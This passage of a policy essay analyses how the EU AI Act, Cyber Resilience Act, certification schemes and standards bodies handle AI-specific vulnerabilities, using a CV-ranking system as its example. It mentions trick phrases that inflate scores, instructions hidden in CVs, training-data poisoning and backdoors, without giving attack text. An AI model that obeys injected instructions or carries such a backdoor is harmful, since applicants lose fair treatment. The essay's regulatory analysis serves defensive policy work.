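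| Disclosure policy and contact address | Researchers and recruiters can report the phrase | Yes |
| Reporting a flaw to the component's maker | The seller of the model may be able to retrain it when the buyer can't | Yes |
| Reporting active exploitation to authorities | Alerts them, but doesn't help to find a fix | Partly |

Manufacturers must "address and remediate" vulnerabilities in relation to the risks, but security updates are only one way of doing so. The provider of a CV-ranking system, for example, could have recruiters check CVs whose scores seem too high for their content, or withdraw the automatic ranking until it has a better model. These measures reduce the harm without fixing the flaw, which may be the most anyone can do.

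The CRA's publication rule works less well. It requires a manufacturer to disclose a vulnerability after releasing a security update, so the duty never applies to a flaw that gets no update. Annex II partly fills this gap by requiring the user instructions to describe any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. Employers could learn from the instructions that unusual wording can distort the ranking, without learning the phrase itself.

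Monitoring published vulnerabilities would also miss most flaws of this kind. A provider can quickly find a bug in the software that runs the model by matching its component list against the CVE catalogue, but it would almost certainly find no entry for the odd phrase.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced, and they cover products that were on the market before then. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. If the CV sorter's provider learned on a Monday morning that people were exploiting the phrase, the early warning would be due on Tuesday morning and the notification on Thursday morning.

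It is debatable whether the duty applies to the phrase. The CRA's definition of active exploitation requires a "malicious actor", and an applicant who copies a tip from a forum may not be one. It is also unclear when a rumour about such a phrase becomes reliable evidence. A provider could reasonably report the first confirmed case and treat later variants as part of it, since it might otherwise have to send a new warning every time somebody posted a phrase that worked.

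### How far have the CRA standards got?

The first standard for the CRA came out on 18 November 2026. The European Commission describes it as a set of generic principles for managing cybersecurity from design to decommissioning, though its link to the standards bodies' announcement lists two documents, EN 40000-1-1 for the vocabulary and EN 40000-1-2 for the principles. The Commission doesn't mention the part on vulnerability handling in its announcement. The enquiry on that part closed in March 2026. As with the AI standards, the presumption of conformity will apply only once the standards are cited.

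More than 30 CRA standards are in development, many of them written by ETSI, which has no role in the AI Act request. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) lists final drafts for product categories such as browsers, routers, password managers and connected toys, with finished versions expected by December 2026. None of the 17 categories is AI or recruitment software, so the CV sorter's provider will have to rely on the general standards, which let each manufacturer decide how much testing is enough based on its own risk assessment.

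These standards could still cover the conventional cybersecurity that the draft AI standard excludes. For installed software, using the CRA standards for passwords, updates and access rights and the AI standard for the model and its data would cover nearly all of Article 15(5). A provider of a web service could follow the same CRA standards voluntarily, but it would get no legal credit for this.

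### Certificates under the Cybersecurity Act

The Cybersecurity Act lets the EU set up certification schemes for digital products, services and processes. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, authorities must presume that a high-risk system with a certificate or statement of conformity from such a scheme meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The presumption applies only to the extent that the certificate or statement covers those requirements, and only if the scheme's reference appears in the Official Journal. Nolte and colleagues point out that the provision seems to adopt the Cybersecurity Act's broader sense of "cybersecurity", which includes accidents.

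No scheme designed for AI systems appears to be in force. The CRA's recitals mention the EUCC, a scheme the Commission adopted in January 2024. It is based on the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating security products, and the CRA connects it with critical products such as smartcards and smart meter gateways.

An AI product could in principle go through the EUCC, but this might do little to uncover AI-specific vulnerabilities. Under the Common Criteria, the developer writes a "security target" that lists the threats the product is meant to resist, and the laboratory evaluates the product against that list. If the CV sorter's target covered stolen passwords and intercepted data but not poisoned training records, the sorter could be certified without anyone examining those records. The presumption of conformity under Article 42(2) would then not extend to poisoning. That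 is legally sound, but an employer who saw the certificate might well assume that it covered the model.

A scheme for AI could do better by setting a minimum list of threats and requiring an outside laboratory to test systems against them, which the AI Act itself doesn't require for recruitment software. The proposed update to the Cybersecurity Act, which Infosecurity Magazine reported on 21 January 2026, won't affect Article 42(2) until the Parliament and the Council adopt it. Even then, someone would still have to write a scheme for AI, so providers can't count on having one by December 2027.

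### Building on a general-purpose model

If the CV sorter runs on another company's large language model, its security depends partly on that company. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures or misuse could harm society on a large scale. Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, including adversarially, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

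The Act defines neither "adequate" nor the "appropriate" of Article 15. As of October 2026, the Commission had requested no standards for these models. It points instead to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that model providers can use to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The Code's security commitment deals mainly with preventing outsiders and insiders from stealing the model's weights. That protects the company that owns the model, and society if the model is dangerous, but it gives a buyer little assurance about poisoned training data or odd phrases.

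The required evaluations examine how someone could misuse the model, such as by automating a cyberattack, but the CV sorter's provider needs to know how someone could manipulate the model itself. A model may obey an instruction hidden in a CV even if it refuses to write malware.

Most of the detailed results go to the Commission's AI Office, not to buyers. According to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), companies that follow the Code must give the AI Office any available reports from external evaluators. The Act also lists a description of adversarial testing among the documents for the AI Office, but not among those for firms that build on a model. Those firms are entitled to information about the model's capabilities and limitations, its technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data. "Limitations" could include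 susceptibility to hidden instructions, but the model's provider decides how much detail to give.

The 2026 amendment improved the buyer's position somewhat. Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement on information and technical access, now expressly covers suppliers of AI models. It exempts free and open-source tools and components but not general-purpose models, so a company that gives away a general-purpose model is still covered. It is hard to see how such a company could make a written agreement with each of the thousands of firms that download its model.

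The amended Article 25(2) goes further for firms that turn someone else's finished AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general chatbot to rank CVs. It requires the original provider to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes" and to give it targeted access for testing. This is the closest the AI Act comes to a right to see a list of a system's weaknesses. But the original provider can avoid this duty with a single sentence in its terms of use clearly specifying that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

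The buyer can test the model from outside, but such tests can't rule out a backdoor, and the buyer can't inspect the original training data unless the seller cooperates. If the seller updates the model on its own servers, earlier test results may no longer hold.

### What the 2026 Action Plan changes

The Commission's Action Plan, published on 7 July 2026, mostly concerns attackers and defenders who use AI, and it creates no new duties for providers of high-risk systems. For attacks on AI, including poisoning and prompt injection, it refers to the "relevant provisions of the AI Act". This supports the view that the CRA's general requirements are not enough on their own.

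Some of its projects could still matter later. The European Commission wants to fund an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, including their cybersecurity, by 2027. It will support the Code of Practice but will not certify anything, and the plan includes no commitment to share the evaluation findings with firms that build on the models. A separate platform, planned for the end of 2026, is for testing AI as a defensive tool, not for checking whether AI systems comply with the Act.

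The plan also calls for a review of whether the ISO/IEC standards for vulnerability disclosure are still adequate, now that AI finds weaknesses faster than people can fix them. The draft prEN 40000-1-3 relies on standards of this kind. Reviewing only speed would help with ordinary bugs, which manufacturers can patch. The review could also consider what a firm should disclose, and to whom, when the weakness is in a model and no patch is expected.

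## Should standards bodies be making these choices?

A narrow definition of "AI-specific vulnerability" lets the CV sorter's provider do less testing but leaves applicants with more of the risk. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations in which applicants have no vote, will write any definition the standard contains. EU product law has relied on private bodies to write standards since 1985, but mostly for products such as toys, where a badly chosen threshold is easier to notice.

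### Technical or political?

In theory, the legislature makes the political decisions and the standards bodies work out the technical detail. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, argues that the AI Act instead "effectively delegates political decisions" to the standards bodies. Napolitano (2026) raises a similar concern in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* about the draft standard on bias, which will help determine what counts as fair. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the consumer organisation BEUC, proposes legally barring standards from defining ethical values or fundamental rights, and making product laws substantive enough to leave standards bodies little discretion.

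The European Commission answered such criticism in February 2026 by pointing to its own controls. It reviews a standard before citing it, and if the European Parliament or a member state formally objects afterwards, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. But it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and fits the law.

These controls have worked at least once. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, could be used for the quality management duty in Article 17. It rejected the standard, partly because the standard's concept of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's. The same objection could apply to the cybersecurity draft's second definition of risk, which concerns losses to an organisation.

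The definition of an AI-specific vulnerability is a harder case. For its final review, the Commission will use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements. Yet the Commission's request allows standards to define terms that the Act leaves open, and defining this one seems to require interpreting Article 15(5).

BEUC's line seems roughly right, though it needs adapting to security. Specialists are best placed to judge whether membership inference works against a given kind of model, but they have no special standing to decide how many suitable applicants may lose an interview before a provider must act. The definition falls somewhere in between, since it describes how attacks work but also changes who has which duties.

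### The complaint to the Ombudsman

On 16 July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees the AI standards. The group had already argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that legislators left the meaning of key terms to standards bodies. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, require consultants to name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. It modelled these requests on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

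The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for the process, which she found difficult to reconcile with the case law. In a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, the Court of Justice had required "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

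The two sides disagree about who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory put civil society at 9% of JTC 21's members, according to Euronews (2025), and counted at least 13 people from Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google. The Commission cites a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Both could be correct, because the Commission's group is much broader. An independent expert may also be a consultant with industry clients, which is why the complaint included a request for clients' names. Outsiders can't check, since the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

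Some public-interest groups do have influence. The small-business group SBS chairs the working group on risk management and quality management, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund such groups, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC, but this money has to cover standards in every field. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures, costs and a lack of specialist skills still hold these groups back.

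The Commission conceded less on openness. The European Commission (2025) had earlier told the complainant that minutes were kept closed for data protection and copyright reasons, and suggested that anyone interested join through a national body. It now added that the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good argument for letting people with an interest take part, but a poor one for withholding their names, since an engineer from a recruitment software firm could still help write the standard if the public knew who employed her.

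Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of the finished texts was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman announced the request two days later.

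The finding clears only the Commission, because the Ombudsman oversees EU institutions, not private associations. It doesn't endorse keeping the minutes closed, and the Ombudsman's suggestions aren't binding. Secrecy also adds little security, because researchers publish most of the attacks that the drafters discuss. Opening the minutes might help applicants' groups learn why the draft's definition of an adversarial example covers only small changes.

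### Where is the cybersecurity agency?

In *The risk of unreliable standards* (Internet Policy Review, 2024), Casarosa criticises the Act for relying on standards while confining ENISA to an advisory forum. The European Parliament had proposed a direct dialogue between ENISA and the AI Board, but the final text left it out. The Commission consults the forum about the requests it sends to CEN and CENELEC, which are themselves members. Casarosa asks how much weight the other members' advice can then have.

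Parts of the essay no longer hold. Casarosa wrote that stakeholders don't discuss the standards, but the cybersecurity draft has since been opened for comment in an enquiry. The objection that Article 15 deals only with training is wrong, because the article also lists adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. The point about expertise holds up better. When the Commission replied to Anjinho, seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. Five came from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act, and only one came from the unit for cybersecurity and digital privacy. The Commission described that official as less actively involved. ENISA could fill this gap without any change to the law if the Commission asked it to review the final text before citation.

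### Paying to read the rules

To read the whole draft, a provider or applicant has to buy it or register with a national body that shows it. The Court of Justice changed the law on access to finished standards on 5 March 2024. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused. EU rules on access to documents allow the Commission to refuse when disclosure would harm commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

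In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), the Court of Justice held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. These standards "form part of EU law" because of their legal effects, and under the rule of law people must have free access to the law. The Commission therefore has to disclose them on request.

The Commission reads the judgment as covering only standards it has cited in the Official Journal, since earlier versions give no presumption of conformity. It cited EN 18286, on quality management, on 14 October 2026, according to Napolitano, but has not cited the cybersecurity draft. On this reading, an applicants' group must pay or register to read a standard while the group can still influence the text, and gets free access once the text is final.

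The Commission's reading of the judgment is plausible for drafts. But *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 30 April 2026 from European Ombudsman Anjinho, points out that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. Someone would have to bring a new case to find out whether the public interest outweighs that harm.

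Free access would also deprive standards bodies of income from sales. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, asks for a solution that is "financially viable". The EU could compensate standards bodies for the lost sales, at least for standards it has ordered. Free access to the cybersecurity standard alone would help users considerably, since the draft doesn't require them to apply any other documents.

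### A fixed text or a process?

If CEN and CENELEC publish the cybersecurity standard in January 2027, as forecast, it will appear three years and eight months after the first request. Part of the delay comes from the need for agreement. The JRC reported in 2024 that experts had often struggled to agree even on the scope of new work items. Attackers can adopt new methods without waiting for agreement. In November 2026, months after the enquiry opened, Clarke and colleagues showed that clean training data can activate poisoned data that had no effect alone. The standard could include that finding only through a late revision.

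A fixed list of attacks still has advantages, because every provider faces the same tests and an assessor can repeat them. The Commission's checklist calls for reproducible tests and leaves "no room for arbitrary choices". But as the list ages, a provider's system can pass every test and still be open to attacks that applicants discuss on public forums.

A standard that requires a process goes out of date more slowly than one that lists attacks. A rule that providers must regularly search for newly published attacks could keep the same wording for ten years, even if the attacks changed every month. But the provider then decides which attacks are relevant, and an assessor without a list has less to check that decision against.

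A standard works best when it combines a short list of compulsory tests, as a minimum, with a process for dealing with anything newer. If the standard required providers to follow the latest edition of an outside catalogue that experts update continuously, the catalogue's editors could change a legal benchmark without a vote or a Commission review. It would be safer to require providers to consult recent sources and explain their choice, without making any one catalogue binding.

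The checklist is an obstacle to such a process because, under it, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a firm's "competence or resources". A rule that someone on the search team must know how to attack machine-learning models is about competence. The Commission did cite EN 18286, which covers how a firm organises itself, but Article 17 requires rules of that kind, whereas Article 15 is about the system. The drafters could avoid this problem by requiring the system's documentation to include evidence of the search, which a firm without the necessary skills would struggle to produce.

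### In what sense can a standard "mandate" anything?

When a standard states that a provider "shall" search for vulnerabilities, the search is a condition for claiming to follow the standard. A provider that skips it loses the presumption of conformity for the requirements concerned, but hasn't broken the law.

Firms can face strong pressure to follow a harmonised standard because, as Anjinho notes in the opening letter, it may in practice be their only way to show compliance. The pressure is weaker for a firm like the CV sorter's provider, which assesses itself whether or not it follows the standard. A careless firm of that kind can therefore skip the search and document a weak alternative.

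A search requirement would have a different effect in each of the instruments available:

| Where the rule stands | Who adopts it | A provider that doesn't search | How to change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Act | Parliament and Council | Breaks the law | New legislation |
| Common specifications | Commission, with a committee of member states | Must justify a solution that is at least equivalent | A new Commission act |
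| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, with citation by the Commission | Must show compliance by other means, without the presumption | Revision and a new citation |
| Guidelines | Commission | Breaks no rule, but may face awkward questions from an inspector | A new version from the Commission |

Only the AI Act can oblige careless firms to look for vulnerabilities. Adding one sentence would be enough, and it could be modelled on the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to "identify and document vulnerabilities". Copying that duty into Article 15 would extend it to recruitment software that runs purely as a web service. The AI Act should not specify how to search, because Parliament and the Council can't amend it every time someone invents an attack.

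The definition is better suited to guidelines than to standards. The Commission must write guidelines on Article 15 anyway, it can correct a bad definition in them without new legislation, and anyone can read them free of charge. JTC 21 could then build its requirements on that definition, which would also ease the problem of a private body interpreting the law.

Common specifications would give the Commission more control, but they are not necessarily more democratic than standards. Casarosa considers the procedure for adopting them less transparent and less participatory than standardisation. Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, wants harmonised standards to remain the main route, and its *Common Specifications* asks for clearer safeguards on openness and legitimacy whenever the Commission uses the alternative. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use common specifications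 for the AI Act, though it would reconsider if a finished standard proved inadequate. It said it could issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delay.

### What standards bodies do well

CEN and CENELEC (2025) defend the system partly on its long record of high-quality standards. That record counts for less in AI security, where many attacks have no settled defence, but the need for expertise is a separate argument for the system. Engineers who build and attack AI systems know which remedies work against which attacks, and many of them work for companies. The Commission would still have to consult them if it wrote the rules itself.

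Reaching consensus is slow, but it exposes rules that don't work, because a hospital supplier and a recruitment firm will notice different faults in the same clause. Once both have argued over it, they are also more likely to apply it than a text they first see in the Official Journal.

Auditors probably gain the most from a standard. Without one, the CV sorter's provider may count a trick phrase as an AI-specific vulnerability while its competitor calls the same thing ordinary model behaviour, and an auditor has to argue with each about the definition before looking at the software. Even an imperfect shared definition lets auditors compare the two firms' searches for vulnerabilities. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, also see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests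 adding a public benchmarking institute to take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. That would suit pass marks well, because it would keep the engineers' methods but let a public body choose the acceptable level.

### The 2026 proposal for a new standardisation regulation

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one on European standardisation. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), the Commission wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines and clarify when it may use common specifications. Under the proposal, outside technical specifications could have a larger role under defined conditions, other standards organisations could contribute, and interim outputs could help firms show conformity. The Commission expects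 savings of €300 million a year (Bonini, *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*, 2026).

The four-year target would not have sped up the cybersecurity standard, which will take less than four years if it appears on the forecast date. Deadlines alone wouldn't have helped much either, since CEN and CENELEC missed both of theirs. Orgalim opposes penalties for delays at the drafting stage, but without some consequence, a clearer deadline would only make standards bodies more aware that they were missing it.

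The provision on interim outputs could matter more. If it had applied in May 2026, the CV sorter's provider might have been able to use the draft as support while designing its tests, more than a year before Article 15 applies. But the draft's mistakes would have gained some legal weight before anyone had dealt with the comments. Wider use of outside specifications involves a similar trade-off. Editors can update a guide such as OWASP's as quickly as attacks change, but they are not accountable to any EU institution.

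On representation, the proposal focuses on smaller firms. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three small-business organisations welcome its aims but call for stronger representation. One of them, SMEunited, had already warned in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. Giving small firms more seats would help the CV sorter's provider but would not help the people whose CVs it sorts.

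None of these measures would make the minutes public or disclose who employs the experts. Free access was at least among the Commission's aims earlier in the year. The EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), which summarises a March hearing held by the EU's economic and social committee, lists the goals a Commission official set out, including carrying out the Court's rulings on public access. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the new regulation, and the Commission's request for the AI standards expires in February 2027, so CEN and CENELEC will almost certainly finish the cybersecurity standard under the old rules.
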